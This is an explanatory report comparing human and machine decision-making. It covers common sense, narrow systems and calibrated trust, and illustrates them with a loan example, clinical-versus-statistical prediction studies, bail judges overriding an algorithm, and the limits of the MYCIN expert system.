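# Human and machine decision-making: common sense, narrow competence and misplaced trust

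## What are common sense, narrow competence and trust?

Automated decision-making is the use of computer programs to make choices that people would otherwise make, or to advise the people who make them. Banks use these programs when deciding who gets a loan, hospitals use them to identify patients whose condition may be getting worse, and e-mail services use them to filter out junk. A good program can do its one job faster and more consistently than a person. It can also make mistakes that hardly any adult would make, typically in cases its makers did not anticipate. Researchers in psychology, economics and computer science have studied why this happens and how much trust such programs deserve. They use several everyday words in a narrower sense than usual.

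### The parts of a decision

Making a decision involves noticing which facts matter, predicting what each option will lead to, weighing how good or bad the possible outcomes are, and acting. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, similarly divide the work into gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Each of these steps can be anything from fully manual to fully automatic, and the level can vary between steps in a single system. A car's satellite navigation, for instance, gathers the data and works out a route, while the driver steers.

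Prediction is the part of decision-making that machines have most often taken over. In *Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity*, the economists Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2019) define prediction as any process that turns known information into new information, so diagnosing an existing illness counts. They use a separate term, judgment, for weighing outcomes. In one of their examples, software reports that a mass in a patient's liver has a 66.6% chance of being benign, a 33.3% chance of being malignant and a 0.1% chance of not being real. To choose whether to do a biopsy, someone still has to decide how bad it would be to cut into a harmless mass and how bad it would be to leave a cancer alone.

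The same point can be expressed mathematically. Judgment determines *u*(*x*, *θ*), the value of taking action *x* when the true state of affairs is *θ*. Prediction determines the probability of each state. The best action is the one with the highest average *u* across the possible states, weighted by those probabilities.

The 2019 chapter assumed that only people could exercise judgment. *The Economics of Bicycles for the Mind* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2025) distinguishes knowing which action suits a situation from noticing that something could be improved, and says that generative AI (systems that produce content such as text and images) provides aspects of both. In older and simpler systems, people do this work beforehand. Designers choose which facts the program will receive, and managers set the level of risk at which it will act. Agrawal and colleagues point out that full automation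 requires somebody to specify the judgment in advance. This is reasonable as long as the cases resemble those the designers and managers imagined.

### Common sense

In this report, common sense means everyday knowledge of things, people and events, and the ability to apply that knowledge to a new situation without instruction. A person with plenty of common sense can still make poor decisions.

*Commonsense Reasoning and Commonsense Knowledge in Artificial Intelligence*, a 2015 review by Davis and Marcus, opens with questions that sound silly. Is Prince William taller than his baby son? Could you make a salad from a polyester shirt? If you push a pin into a carrot, which one ends up with a hole? People can work out the last answer because they know roughly what hard, sharp things do to softer ones. Hardly anyone has learned it as a fact about pins and carrots. This is why the definition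 of common sense needs to include reasoning as well as knowledge.

Davis and Marcus also give the example of a robot waiter that fetches a wine glass and finds a dead cockroach at the bottom. It should not pour the wine. Few texts mention this and it seldom happens, so they suppose that an intelligent robot would infer the answer when needed rather than have it stored. Likewise, a cleaning robot that meets a cat should not run it over, sweep it up or put it away on a shelf. The review's assessment of the AI of its day is out of date, but its examples are still a good guide to what "common sense" covers.

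Part of common sense is a rough understanding of physics. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, used a glass of water on his podium as an example in a 1984 lecture, part of which appears as *Common Sense Knowledge*. If he knocked it off, everyone present would know that the glass would break, that the water would spill within a fraction of a second, and that it would not splash even ten feet. People don't work this out from the equations of fluid flow, because they lack the measurements the equations require and could not finish the calculations in time to jump out of the way. Common sense also includes knowledge of people's beliefs and wishes, such as knowing that a patient may refuse a foul-tasting medicine until someone explains why it is necessary.

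### Three kinds of system

The oldest kind of automated system follows hand-written rules. In a tax calculator, for example, a programmer has written down which rate applies above which income, and the program applies it. MYCIN, a medical program from the 1970s that recommended antibiotics, also worked from rules.

A model trained for one task learns its behaviour from examples. To make a spam filter, developers collect messages that people have already sorted into junk and legitimate mail, and a training procedure adjusts the numbers inside the model until its output mostly matches the sorting. The developers don't have to write down what junk looks like. Learning from examples is therefore useful for skills that people have but cannot put into words. Agrawal and colleagues give the example of recognising a familiar face, which most people do easily but would struggle to explain.

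General-purpose models also learn from data, but the data is far more varied, and one user can apply the same model to many unrelated tasks, such as drafting a letter, explaining a contract and writing a computer program. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines general-purpose AI by this range of tasks, in contrast to systems that specialise in one function or domain. Most general-purpose models are large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, which learn from very large collections of text.

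A narrow system, such as a tax calculator or a spam filter, is built or trained for a single kind of task. Narrow competence is the ability to do such a task well, which doesn't imply competence at any other. The task can be difficult. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) counts self-driving cars as narrow systems, although driving demands a lot of a person. Companies also adapt general-purpose models to one job, such as answering questions about a phone bill. The job is narrow, but the model was trained on a wide range of material.

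### A loan application

Suppose an applicant asks a bank for $10,000. The bank will earn $1,000 if the borrower repays and lose $10,000 if the borrower defaults. If *p* is the probability of default, lending pays only when (1 − *p*) × 1,000 is greater than *p* × 10,000, or when *p* is below about 9%. The bank's managers weighed these outcomes in advance and set the limit at 9%.

The bank has a scoring model trained on 50,000 earlier loans. It receives the applicant's income for each of the last six months, existing debts, record of late payments and years with their current employer. This applicant's income fell by half four months ago. Among earlier borrowers, a fall like that usually meant a lost job, and many of those borrowers stopped paying. The model estimates a 14% risk of default and recommends refusal. At that risk, the bank would expect to lose $540 on the loan.

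The loan officer has the same figures and a letter in which the employer confirms that the applicant is on parental leave and will return to full pay in two months. The officer may never have handled such a case, but knows that leave ends and that the applicant still has a job. The officer estimates the risk at 4%, which would give the bank an expected gain of $560, and approves the loan. This is an override, a person's decision to depart from a system's recommendation.

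The officer could be wrong, because childcare is expensive and some parents return to work part-time. If the applicant repays, that will be only weak evidence that the officer was right, since most borrowers with a 14% risk repay too. The model also has advantages. Its score is based on more loans than the officer will handle in a career, and it can detect combinations of small debts and late payments that nobody in the branch has noticed. It gives the same score to the same figures every time. But its inputs don't include the reason for the fall in income, and calculating more carefully with the existing inputs will not reveal it.

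Several terms for learned systems fit this case:

- The 50,000 loans make up the training distribution, the range and mix of cases from which a system learned.
- The link between a fall in income and default is a shortcut, a pattern that predicts the right answer in the training data but not in general.
- If a new law doubled the length of parental leave, applicants like this one would become common. The bank would then face a distribution shift, a difference between the cases a system learned from and the cases it meets in use.
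- The 14% looks like any other score, and nothing about it warns the officer that the case is unusual. Brittleness is failure of this sort, just outside the intended scope and with no sign that the case lies beyond it.

A hand-written rule that refuses anyone whose income has dropped by more than 40% would also turn this applicant down, but staff could at least read the rule and see why. The officer could instead paste the employer's letter into a general-purpose model and ask for an assessment. The model's training data will have included a good deal about parental leave, so its answer may well take the leave into account. The bank would have to test whether it does so every time.

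### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

Whether the officer accepts the 14% depends partly on trust. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) treats trust as an attitude, a person's expectation that someone else or a machine will help them reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and they stand to lose by it. Reliance is the behaviour of acting on a system's output, whatever one feels about the system. Trustworthiness is how capable the system is of doing the job.

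Trusting a model and using it do not always go together. An officer may trust the model but not use it because starting it up takes longer than deciding by hand, or distrust it but follow it because the bank insists. Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed experiments in which people made decisions with AI advice. Their paper, *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, notes that recent evidence gives little support for using measures of trust to judge whether people rely on a system at the right moments. So even if a staff survey showed high trust in the scoring model, the bank would still know little about how often its officers accept the model's mistakes.

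Calibrated trust matches how often the system is right on the kind of case at hand. Lee and See observe that trust can reflect what a particular function can do in a particular situation, or it can extend to the whole system. An officer with calibrated trust would rely on the model for applicants with steady salaries and check its output more carefully when an income has changed for an unusual reason.

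Poor calibration leads to two opposite failures, which Parasuraman and Riley gave their standard names in 1997. Misuse is relying on automation too much, and disuse is neglecting or underusing it. Lee and See illustrate misuse with the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, which ran aground after its crew failed to step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned. Their example of disuse is paper-mill operators who rejected automated controllers and so lost much of the benefit. Parasuraman and Riley also describe abuse, in which designers and managers automate a function without due regard for how the people around it will perform, which can encourage both misuse and disuse.

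For a single piece of advice from a system, over-reliance means accepting it when it is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting it when it is right. Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated recommendation instead of checking for oneself. If the loan officer signs the mistaken refusal without opening the employer's letter, the officer has over-relied on the model, and automation bias is a likely cause.

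Disuse often starts with false alarms. According to Parasuraman and Riley, designers often fail to consider how rare a condition is when they decide how readily an alarm should go off. Positive predictive value is the share of a system's alarms that are true. Suppose that 50 of every 1,000 applicants would default, and that the model flags 40 of them along with 95 applicants who would have repaid. Its positive predictive value is 40/135, or about 30%. In a wealthier district where only 10 in 1,000 would default, a model with the same rates of detection and error would flag 8 of those and 99 others. Fewer than one in thirteen of its alarms would be true, so officers there would be partly justified in ignoring them.

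A general-purpose model can answer the same question differently on different attempts, so its accuracy must also be distinguished from its consistency. Accuracy is the share of attempts that are right, and consistency is the share of questions answered correctly on every attempt. If a model attempts each of ten questions ten times, always failing one question and never failing the others, its accuracy and consistency are both 90%. If it instead fails each question once, its accuracy is still 90% but its consistency is zero.

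### Evidence from familiar cases

The bank in the example can cite a good record. But suppose that only 100 of the 50,000 earlier loans went to people on parental leave. If the model were wrong about all 100, its overall accuracy would fall by only 0.2 percentage points, which no manager would notice. Refusals make the problem even harder to see, because the bank never finds out whether an applicant it refused would have repaid the loan.

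Davis and Marcus point out that in many fields a few common categories account for most cases and a long tail of rare ones accounts for the rest, so a system can produce promising early results while still failing on much of the tail. Bengio and colleagues describe a somewhat different problem with general-purpose models, an "evaluation gap" in which results on tests before release do not reliably predict how useful or risky a model will be in practice. People deciding how far to trust a system have to rely mostly on its success with familiar cases, which is weak evidence of how it will handle unfamiliar ones.

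## When do people judge better than machines, and when worse?

The loan officer who approved the parental-leave application went against the scoring model because of a fact missing from its inputs. There are two bodies of evidence on how well people do in such cases. Studies of firefighters, nurses and other professionals at work describe them handling difficult situations with great skill, while studies that compare experts' predictions with those of simple formulas mostly find the formulas at least as accurate.

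In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein tried to reconcile their views of expert intuition. Kahneman, a psychologist, had spent much of his career running experiments in which intuition went wrong, while Klein had spent much of his studying experts whose intuition worked. They expected to disagree but mostly didn't, because they had been studying different kinds of decision.

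### How people handle unfamiliar situations

The commander of a firefighting company has to decide quickly and with incomplete information, and has no time to list the options and compare them. In 1986 Klein and two colleagues studied how commanders manage this. They expected to find commanders choosing between two options, but the commanders usually thought of only one. Kahneman and Klein describe the process in these steps:

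- The commander recognises the fire as similar to ones they have fought or imagined before, and a plausible action comes to mind.
- They imagine carrying out that action in this building and look for problems.
- If the action would work, they give the order. If it has a flaw, they adjust it. If they can't easily adjust it, they turn to the next most plausible action and imagine that.

Suppose a commander's experience of other fires first suggests sending a crew up the main staircase. The commander then imagines the next few minutes in this building, realises that the fire on the floor below could cut off the crew's way out, and decides to use a ladder at the back instead. The bank's scoring model converts the applicant's figures into a score without any equivalent check.

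People often can't explain what they have recognised. Nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit could identify babies with life-threatening infections before blood tests came back positive, but at first they could not describe how. Researchers asked them about particular babies and drew out a range of signs. A few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults, and some had not yet appeared in the nursing or medical literature, so a warning system built from the textbooks of the time would have left them out.

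Recognition is less useful when nothing similar has happened before. In *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People*, Lake, Ullman and colleagues (2017) argue that people also rely on causal models, or mental accounts of what makes things happen. These models let people learn a lot from very few examples. Someone who has seen one Segway can recognise others, guess what the handlebar is for and imagine a version with three wheels.

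The same paper compares people with a 2015 program at playing the video game Frostbite, in which the player builds an igloo by jumping between ice floes. The program practised for about 924 hours of game time and a professional player for about two, yet the program scored less than a tenth as much. Later programs have learned such games from far less practice, so the size of the gap is out of date. A less dated observation in the paper is that a person who understands Frostbite can immediately play it with a new aim, such as getting the lowest possible score, because they know what each action causes.

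The loan officer, too, used a causal model to work out that the applicant's pay would probably recover. Causal knowledge also helps people notice when a rule does not apply. An officer who knows why a bank would refuse applicants whose income has fallen sharply can see that the reason does not hold for someone on leave. Kahneman and Klein count the ability to recognise an abnormal situation as one sign of real expertise.

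### When intuition deserves trust

For Kahneman and Klein, skilled intuition is a form of recognition. Something in the situation acts as a cue, the cue brings stored knowledge to mind, and that knowledge contains the answer. This can only work under two conditions:

- **A regular environment.** The cues that a person can observe now must have a dependable link with what happens later.
- **A good opportunity to learn.** The person must have had enough practice, with feedback good enough to show which cues matter.

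A burning building probably gives some sign before it collapses, and a baby with an infection probably shows some change before it is obviously ill. An experienced fire commander or nurse has had many chances to learn those signs. A trader's hunch that a share will rise deserves less trust, because if public information could predict the rise, buyers would already have pushed up the price. Long-range political forecasting also lacks regular signs to learn from. The psychologist Philip Tetlock followed experts' political forecasts for years and found them no more accurate than those of untrained newspaper readers.

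A regular environment can still involve chance. Good poker players lose many hands they played well, but they learn to identify favourable bets and come out ahead over time.

Some professionals get plenty of practice but little feedback. Dawes, Faust and Meehl (1993), in *Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction*, ask how many clinical psychologists check years later whether a client's diagnosis or forecast was correct. Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early 20th-century doctor who believed he could sense which patients would develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues without washing his hands between patients, so his predictions came true because he was spreading the disease.

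Larrick and Feiler's *Expertise in Decision Making* describes a consensus since the 1990s that expertise of this kind exists but develops only under conditions that researchers can specify. To the expert, a baseless intuition feels the same as a sound one. As a young man in the Israeli army, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training and left each interview convinced that he knew how the candidate would perform. Results from the training school showed that his assessments had almost no predictive value, yet his sense of understanding each new candidate remained as strong as before.

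Human expertise can be brittle, as automated systems are. A fire commander's experience may be an excellent guide in ordinary houses but a poor one in a skyscraper with unexpected damage to the heat shielding around its supports, and the commander may feel equally sure in both. People have an advantage over machines here only if they notice that the skyscraper is different, and they only sometimes do.

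### Inconsistent judges and patchy expertise

An expert who judges the same file twice may give different answers. An experiment that Lewis Goldberg reported in 1970 showed how much this inconsistency matters. He asked 29 clinicians to judge from patients' scores on the 11 scales of a personality test whether each patient was psychotic or neurotic. The full set contained 861 patients whom other people had already diagnosed. For each clinician, Goldberg calculated a formula that reproduced as closely as possible the weight the clinician seemed to give each scale. He then applied the formulas to a new set of cases, which the clinicians also judged.

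The formulas were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they imitated. They contained no knowledge the clinicians lacked, since Goldberg had derived them from the clinicians' own answers. Kahneman and Klein think the only plausible explanation is that each clinician had a reasonable general approach but applied it inconsistently, while the formula applied it the same way in every case.

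Kahneman and Klein describe most professional expertise as "fractionated", meaning that the same person is skilled at some parts of a job and unskilled at others. An auditor may be good at checking unpaid invoices but much worse at spotting signs of fraud. Weather forecasters predict temperature and ordinary rain better than hail. In a 1992 review, James Shanteau listed livestock judges, test pilots and accountants among the professions that develop real expertise, and stockbrokers, court judges and people who select job candidates among those that don't. He put nurses, physicians and auditors on both lists.

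An organisation that wants a person to catch a system's mistakes has to ask whether that person has had the chance to become good at the particular kind of case involved, because even twenty years in the profession doesn't show that they have.

### Experts against formulas

In his 1954 book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, the psychologist Paul Meehl asked whether an expert or a formula better predicts what a person will do when both have the same information about that person. Prediction is called "clinical" when an expert combines the information in their head, whether or not they work in a clinic, and "mechanical" when a fixed procedure combines it. The procedure may be a set of hand-written rules, but in most of this research it is a statistical formula fitted to past cases, similar to the bank's scoring model but simpler.

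Recht (2025), in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, describes the earliest study that Meehl found. In the 1920s the sociologist Ernest Burgess collected 21 facts about prisoners in Illinois, such as age, offence and whether they had held a job. He gave each prisoner one point for every favourable fact. Of the 68 men with at least 16 points, one offended again after release, compared with 19 of the 25 men with fewer than five.

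Burgess compared his method with the opinions of two prison psychiatrists. The table gives the share of each type of prediction that proved correct.

| | Correct when predicting success on parole | Correct when predicting a violation |
|---|---|---|
| First psychiatrist | 85% | 30% |
| Second psychiatrist | 80% | 51% |
| Burgess's points | 86% | 51% |

The points did about as well as the better psychiatrist on each type of prediction. They also produced a prediction for every prisoner, whereas the psychiatrists could mark a man as uncertain. The gap between the psychiatrists was wide enough that a prisoner's prospects of parole could have depended a good deal on which of them read his file.

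Dawes and colleagues list ten areas in which later studies favoured the formula, including bankruptcy, psychiatric diagnosis and success in military training. In one of these studies, which is close to the loan example, loan officers examined financial information about 60 firms and tried to pick out the 30 that would go bankrupt within three years. They were right 74% of the time, against 82% for a statistical method.

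The formulas in these studies were often poor predictors themselves. In Pennsylvania, parole interviewers rated prisoners' prospects, and researchers followed the prisoners for a year after their release. No rating had a correlation above 0.06 with any of the main outcomes, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. A formula that used three facts about the prisoner's record reached 0.22, which was better than the interviewers but would still have been wrong about many individuals.

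*Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) pooled 136 studies of human health and behaviour. Mechanical prediction was about 10% more accurate than expert judgement on average. Depending on the analysis, it was substantially better in 33–47% of the studies and substantially worse in 6–16%. In the rest, the two were about equally accurate. The pattern held across tasks, types of expert and levels of experience. Experts did relatively worse when the information included an interview. Recht cites a 2006 meta-analysis with similar results, in which 52% of 48 comparisons favoured statistics, 10% favoured the expert and 38% were about even.

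Most of the exceptions that Dawes and colleagues discuss come from medicine, where the doctors had information that the formula lacked. In one, a specialist who had examined the patients and taken their histories predicted the outcome of critical illness better than a standard scoring system did. The loan officer also has information that the formula lacks. But extra information does not guarantee a better decision. A university admissions committee with full application files predicted students' success less well than the students' previous grades alone did. A later version of the critical-care scoring system was better than doctors at predicting which patients would survive to leave hospital.

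People supply observations that formulas need. In a study of Hodgkin's disease, then a fatal cancer, pathologists rated biopsy slides on nine features and for overall severity. The overall ratings were almost unrelated to how long patients survived, but a formula that combined their nine separate ratings predicted survival modestly well. The pathologists had noticed relevant features but combined them badly in their overall ratings.

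Critics have found possible flaws in individual studies. Staff on a psychiatric ward may predict that a patient will become violent and then take precautions that prevent it, so a correct prediction looks wrong. Parole interviewers' ratings may look useless because the prisoners they rated worst were never released. Dawes and colleagues reply that the critics need a new excuse for each study and rarely have data to support it. That reply is fair for the general pattern, but the parole objection identifies a real problem, which researchers later tackled directly with data on bail.

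### What the comparisons share

The studies cover many professions but set much the same kind of task. Recht identifies its main features: the possible outcomes are few, such as repaying or defaulting; somebody has already decided which facts matter and put them into a form that a machine can read; and the researchers judge people and machines by their average performance over many cases.

He argues that these conditions favour the formula almost by definition. The argument starts with everyone for whom the recorded facts are identical. Call those facts *x*, and let *q* be the share of this group for whom the outcome happens. A formula must give the whole group the same prediction, *p*. If *S*(*p*, 1) is the penalty when the outcome happens and *S*(*p*, 0) the penalty when it doesn't, the average penalty for the group is

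*q* × *S*(*p*, 1) + (1 − *q*) × *S*(*p*, 0).

Apart from the choice of penalty, the best *p* depends only on *q*, the frequency of the outcome among people with the same recorded facts. One common penalty is the squared error, known as the Brier score. With it, the average works out as

(*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*).

Nobody can reduce the second part without more information. The first part falls to zero when the prediction equals the frequency.

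Suppose that 20 of 100 prisoners with identical records will offend again. Predicting a 20% risk for all of them gives an average penalty of 0.16. If an interviewer instead gives half of them 10% and the other half 30%, based on impressions unrelated to who will reoffend, the average prediction is still 20%, but the penalty rises to 0.17. The inconsistency that Goldberg found makes predictions worse in this way. To get below 0.16, the interviewer would need information that helps distinguish the 20 from the other 80.

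The argument is limited because nobody knows *q* in advance. The formula has to use the frequency among past cases, which works only while future cases resemble them. Recht warns that statistical rules lose accuracy as populations change, and that some medical risk scores stay in use unchanged for decades. Dawes and colleagues point out that an organisation can update a formula as results come in, while experts often receive no systematic feedback. Both points are correct, and which matters more depends on whether anyone updates the formula.

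The mathematics does not explain why crude formulas did so well. Burgess gave all his 21 facts equal weight, which is unlikely to have been ideal. But according to Dawes and colleagues, exact weights often make little difference as long as each fact counts in the right direction. This is particularly true when the facts overlap, as previous arrests and breaches of prison rules do. So even a rough formula can be hard to improve on.

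Much of what people do at work falls outside these comparisons. A fire commander has to think of an action without a list of possible outcomes to choose from. A manager has to decide which outcome is worth predicting. Meehl himself thought that open-ended questions needed an expert, and he objected when readers thought he wanted to get rid of clinicians.

The comparisons also concern narrow systems, so they show little about a general-purpose model that can read an employer's letter along with the figures. Recht notes that large language models can now process detailed patient records, so machines can read a much wider range of information than they could in 1954. A machine may now be able to use some of the extra information that used to give the expert an edge.

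### The broken leg

Meehl's best-known example concerns an exception. If records show that a professor goes to the cinema on 90% of Fridays, a formula based on them will predict a 90% chance that he goes this Friday. Anyone who knows that he has just broken his leg will put the chance close to zero, and will almost certainly be right.

The broken-leg example is often used to defend experts' freedom to override a formula, but Meehl drew a more cautious lesson from it. Experts may well be able to notice unusual cases, but they may also see exceptions where there are none. The only way to find out is to count how often they are right when they override the formula.

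A hypothetical model makes yes-or-no predictions about 1,000 cases, of which 990 are ordinary and 10 are broken-leg cases. It is right about 891 of the ordinary cases, or 90%, and wrong about all 10 broken-leg cases. Its overall accuracy is therefore 89.1%.

An expert who overrides the model on exactly those 10 cases raises the total to 901. Now suppose the expert spots all 10 but also mistakes 90 typical ordinary cases for special ones. The model was right about 81 of those 90, so overriding it on all of them turns 81 right answers into wrong ones and the 9 wrong answers into right ones. The total is then 891 + 10 − 81 + 9 = 829.

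The expert in this second example caught every special case but still did much more harm than good. With yes-or-no predictions, overriding helps only if the model is wrong in more than half of the cases the expert overrides. Here, the benefit disappears once the expert overrides about 12 ordinary cases along with the 10 special ones.

The calculation treats all mistakes as equally bad, but often they aren't. At the bank, one default costs as much as ten repaid loans earn. An officer who correctly blocks one bad loan can therefore wrongly refuse nine good ones and still leave the bank better off. But an officer who approves loans against the model's advice, as in the parental-leave case, needs to be right at least ten times for each default to avoid losing the bank money.

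There is some evidence that people make too many exceptions to statistical rules. Dawes and colleagues describe an experiment in which people guessed which of two baseball players had won an award. The researchers told them, correctly, that choosing the player from the higher-placed team would be right 70% of the time. Participants who knew a lot about baseball did worse than those who knew less, apparently because they used the rule less often. Both groups did worse than they would have by using it every time. Dawes and colleagues add that researchers have tested this in only a few settings.

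Robyn Dawes looked for exceptions to a cutoff rule among applicants to a graduate programme at the University of Oregon. He told the admissions committee that he was screening out everyone below a certain combination of grades and test scores, but he repeatedly forwarded applicants below the cutoff who seemed to have some special strength. His colleagues never noticed, and they did not rate any of these applicants highly enough to have a chance of admission. For every such applicant, there was one above the cutoff with a comparable strength.

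The loan officer's letter is a better reason to override the model than most hunches, since it comes from the employer and bears directly on whether the applicant will be able to pay. An officer who overrides the model because the applicant seemed sincere has much less evidence.

### Bail judges who overrode an algorithm

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2025), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, did the counting that Meehl called for, using real decisions. They studied judges in a large city in the mid-Atlantic United States who decide whether to release defendants before trial. By law, these judges are meant to release most defendants while keeping down pretrial misconduct (missing a court date or being arrested again). An algorithm gives each defendant risk scores from 1 to 6, based on factors such as age at first arrest and previous convictions, and recommends release or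 detention. Its developers built this narrow system, which uses a simple points scale, from the city's own data.

A 2023 working paper by Angelova and colleagues covers 37,855 cases and 62 judges between October 2016 and March 2020. The judges detained 12% of the defendants the algorithm recommended releasing, and released 54% of those it recommended detaining.

It is hard to tell whether these overrides were good decisions, partly because a judge may simply be more lenient than the algorithm, without disagreeing about who is risky. The researchers therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. If a judge released 85% of defendants, they asked how much misconduct there would have been if the court had released the 85% with the lowest risk scores.

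The other problem, which critics also raised about the parole studies, is that nobody can observe what a detained defendant would have done after release. The researchers used the court's shift system, which in effect assigned judges at random to defendants arrested at the same time and place. Each judge therefore saw a similar mix of defendants, but some judges released many more than others did. The researchers plotted the misconduct rate among each judge's defendants against the judge's release rate and extended the trend to a release rate of 100%. This gave an estimate for all defendants, including those the judges had detained. The researchers repeated the procedure for defendants below each of several risk scores.

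An estimated 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm. On average, misconduct was 2.4 percentage points higher than it would have been if the court had followed the algorithm at the same release rates. About 69% of the judges did worse than if they had picked the same number of defendants at random, although the margin of error is wide. Of the defendants the judges released, 15.9% committed misconduct, compared with an estimated 14.7% if everybody had been released. This means the judges as a group were detaining people who were slightly safer than those they released.

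The other 10% of judges did better than the algorithm. A few of the 62 judges could have beaten it by luck, so the researchers adjusted for chance and also compared each judge's earlier cases with the later ones. Judges who did well in the first half tended to do well in the second, with a correlation of 0.64 after allowing for statistical noise, so at least part of the difference was skill.

The better judges did not override the algorithm less often, and they had no more years of experience. They also treated the facts that the algorithm used in much the same way as their colleagues. Former police officers were less likely to be among them. The main difference seems to lie in how judges used information that the algorithm left out:

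- In a survey, the better judges put more weight on mental health, substance abuse and defendants' financial resources. The weaker judges put more weight on demographic factors, including race.
- The weaker judges were more reluctant to release people who had no telephone number or who lived in another state, although neither fact was a particularly good predictor of misconduct.
- The weaker judges released fewer people after a hearing about an unrelated defendant who had been free before trial and was then arrested for a serious violent crime. Their release rate fell by 5.6 percentage points over the next four shifts. The better judges' rate hardly changed.

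Angelova and colleagues call this evidence suggestive, and it can't show that a judge who started asking about substance abuse would become more accurate. But it fits the broken-leg calculation well. Both groups of judges made exceptions about equally often, and what mattered was whether their reasons had anything to do with the risk.

Other aims, such as preventing violent crime in particular or treating racial groups more equally, do not seem to explain the weaker judges' results. The researchers found similar results when they repeated the analysis for violent offences alone and when they weighted each type of misconduct by its cost to society. Judges who were more accurate than the algorithm also tended to have smaller racial disparities in their decisions.

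The judges had little chance to develop the kind of intuition that fire commanders have. They usually decided from a written report before the hearing, which generally lasted less than five minutes. They could never learn how a detained defendant would have behaved. When a released defendant was arrested again, the new case generally went to a different judge. On Kahneman and Klein's account, experience should barely improve accuracy under such conditions, and in this court it made no detectable difference.

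Taking away the judges' power to override would have reduced misconduct overall, but it would also have removed the improvements the best judges were making. The court could not easily have let only those judges keep the power, because even with more than three years of cases, the estimates for individual judges are generally too imprecise to show reliably how well each one performed.

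## Why did programs built from hand-written rules lack common sense?

The bank's scoring model and the bail algorithm were both built from records of past cases. In the 1970s and early 1980s, the best-known programs for giving expert advice, which researchers called expert systems, worked from hand-written rules instead.

John McCarthy's 1984 lecture, *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense*, called these programs brittle because they were hard to extend beyond their planned scope and seldom recognised their own limits. His main example was MYCIN, a program that recommended antibiotics. Its task was so narrow that its designers could leave out most everyday knowledge. Researchers who tried to write down that everyday knowledge found it much harder than writing down medical knowledge.

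### How MYCIN worked

A team at Stanford University built MYCIN to advise doctors on blood infections and meningitis, an inflammation of the membranes around the brain. The doctor typed answers to 50 or 60 questions about the patient, and the program printed a list of likely bacteria and a course of drugs.

According to van Melle's *The Structure of the MYCIN System*, MYCIN had about 500 rules, each with a pattern part and an action part. One rule applied to organisms that were gram-negative (the result of a standard staining test), rod-shaped and able to grow without oxygen. It treated these traits as suggestive evidence that the organism belonged to the group *Bacteroides*, with a strength of 0.6 on a scale from −1 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). If the doctor was unsure about one of the conditions, MYCIN lowered the strength of the conclusion.

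MYCIN applies its rules by working backwards from a goal:

1. If the goal is to identify an organism, it looks up every rule that has an organism's identity in its action part.
2. It compares the pattern part of each rule with the facts about the patient. When a fact is missing, finding it becomes a smaller goal with its own set of rules.
3. If no rule supplies the missing fact, MYCIN asks the doctor. If the doctor doesn't know either, it skips the rule that needed the fact.

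The doctor can type "WHY" in reply to a question, and MYCIN will display the rule that it is trying to apply.

*An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979) tested MYCIN on ten difficult cases of meningitis. Eight specialists from other institutions rated ten prescriptions for each case, without knowing who had written them or that one came from a computer. They found 65% of MYCIN's prescriptions acceptable, compared with an average of 55.5% for five specialists at Stanford and 30% for a medical student. The drugs MYCIN chose covered every treatable cause, while two of the five Stanford specialists each failed to cover one.

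Ten cases is a small sample, though the program also did well in other tests on several hundred. A more important limitation is that every patient in the trial had infectious meningitis. The results show that MYCIN was very good at the task it was built for, but they don't show how it would handle a patient with some other problem.

### The cholera patient

McCarthy reported that when a user told MYCIN a patient had cholera bacteria in his intestines, the program recommended two weeks of tetracycline, an antibiotic, and nothing else. The drug would presumably kill the bacteria, but the patient would probably die long before the two weeks ended, because cholera causes severe fluid loss.

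McCarthy gave this as an example of MYCIN having no information about its limitations. He also described the program's ontology, the set of things it can hold information about, which included bacteria, symptoms, tests, sites of infection, antibiotics and treatments. It did not include illness or death, so MYCIN could not represent the possibility of a patient dying before finishing the tablets.

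MYCIN also did not predict what a treatment would do. Its rules went straight from facts about the patient to a choice of drugs. The specialists who supplied the rules had thought about the effects of the drugs, but the program contained only their conclusions. McCarthy's *Common Sense Knowledge* points out that a doctor therefore couldn't ask MYCIN what would happen if the patient took penicillin, or when the patient would be ready to go home. Cholera was especially awkward because the antibiotic kills the bacteria while the patient is losing fluid, and the formal methods that McCarthy knew of could not conveniently describe simultaneous events.

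In other cases MYCIN's limits were obvious. It had a fixed list of 120 organisms, and scientists only understood the bacterium that causes Legionnaires' disease after the program was finished. A doctor who typed in the bacterium's name got the reply "unrecognized response". This was a much safer failure than the cholera prescription, which looked like any other advice.

McCarthy also told MYCIN that a sample of amniotic fluid, which surrounds a baby in the womb, had come from a male patient. MYCIN accepted this, according to *Major Lessons from This Work*, the final chapter of a book by the program's makers. The program had a rule that male patients are not pregnant, which spared doctors some silly questions, but nothing connected that rule to the source of a sample.

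A person who knows that men don't get pregnant can use that fact wherever it matters, but a rule like MYCIN's works only in the procedure its author had in mind. McCarthy gave the example that objects often make a noise when they collide. People can use this fact to make a noise, avoid making one or explain one they have heard. They can also use it to work out that a dog will bark if an intruder steps on the gravel.

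### Leaving common sense to the doctor

McCarthy thought that MYCIN did reasonably well without common sense, as long as its user had some and understood the program's limitations. In *What is common sense and what programs need it* (1983), he argued more generally that until programs have some common sense of their own, a person will have to judge whether a program is usable in a given situation.

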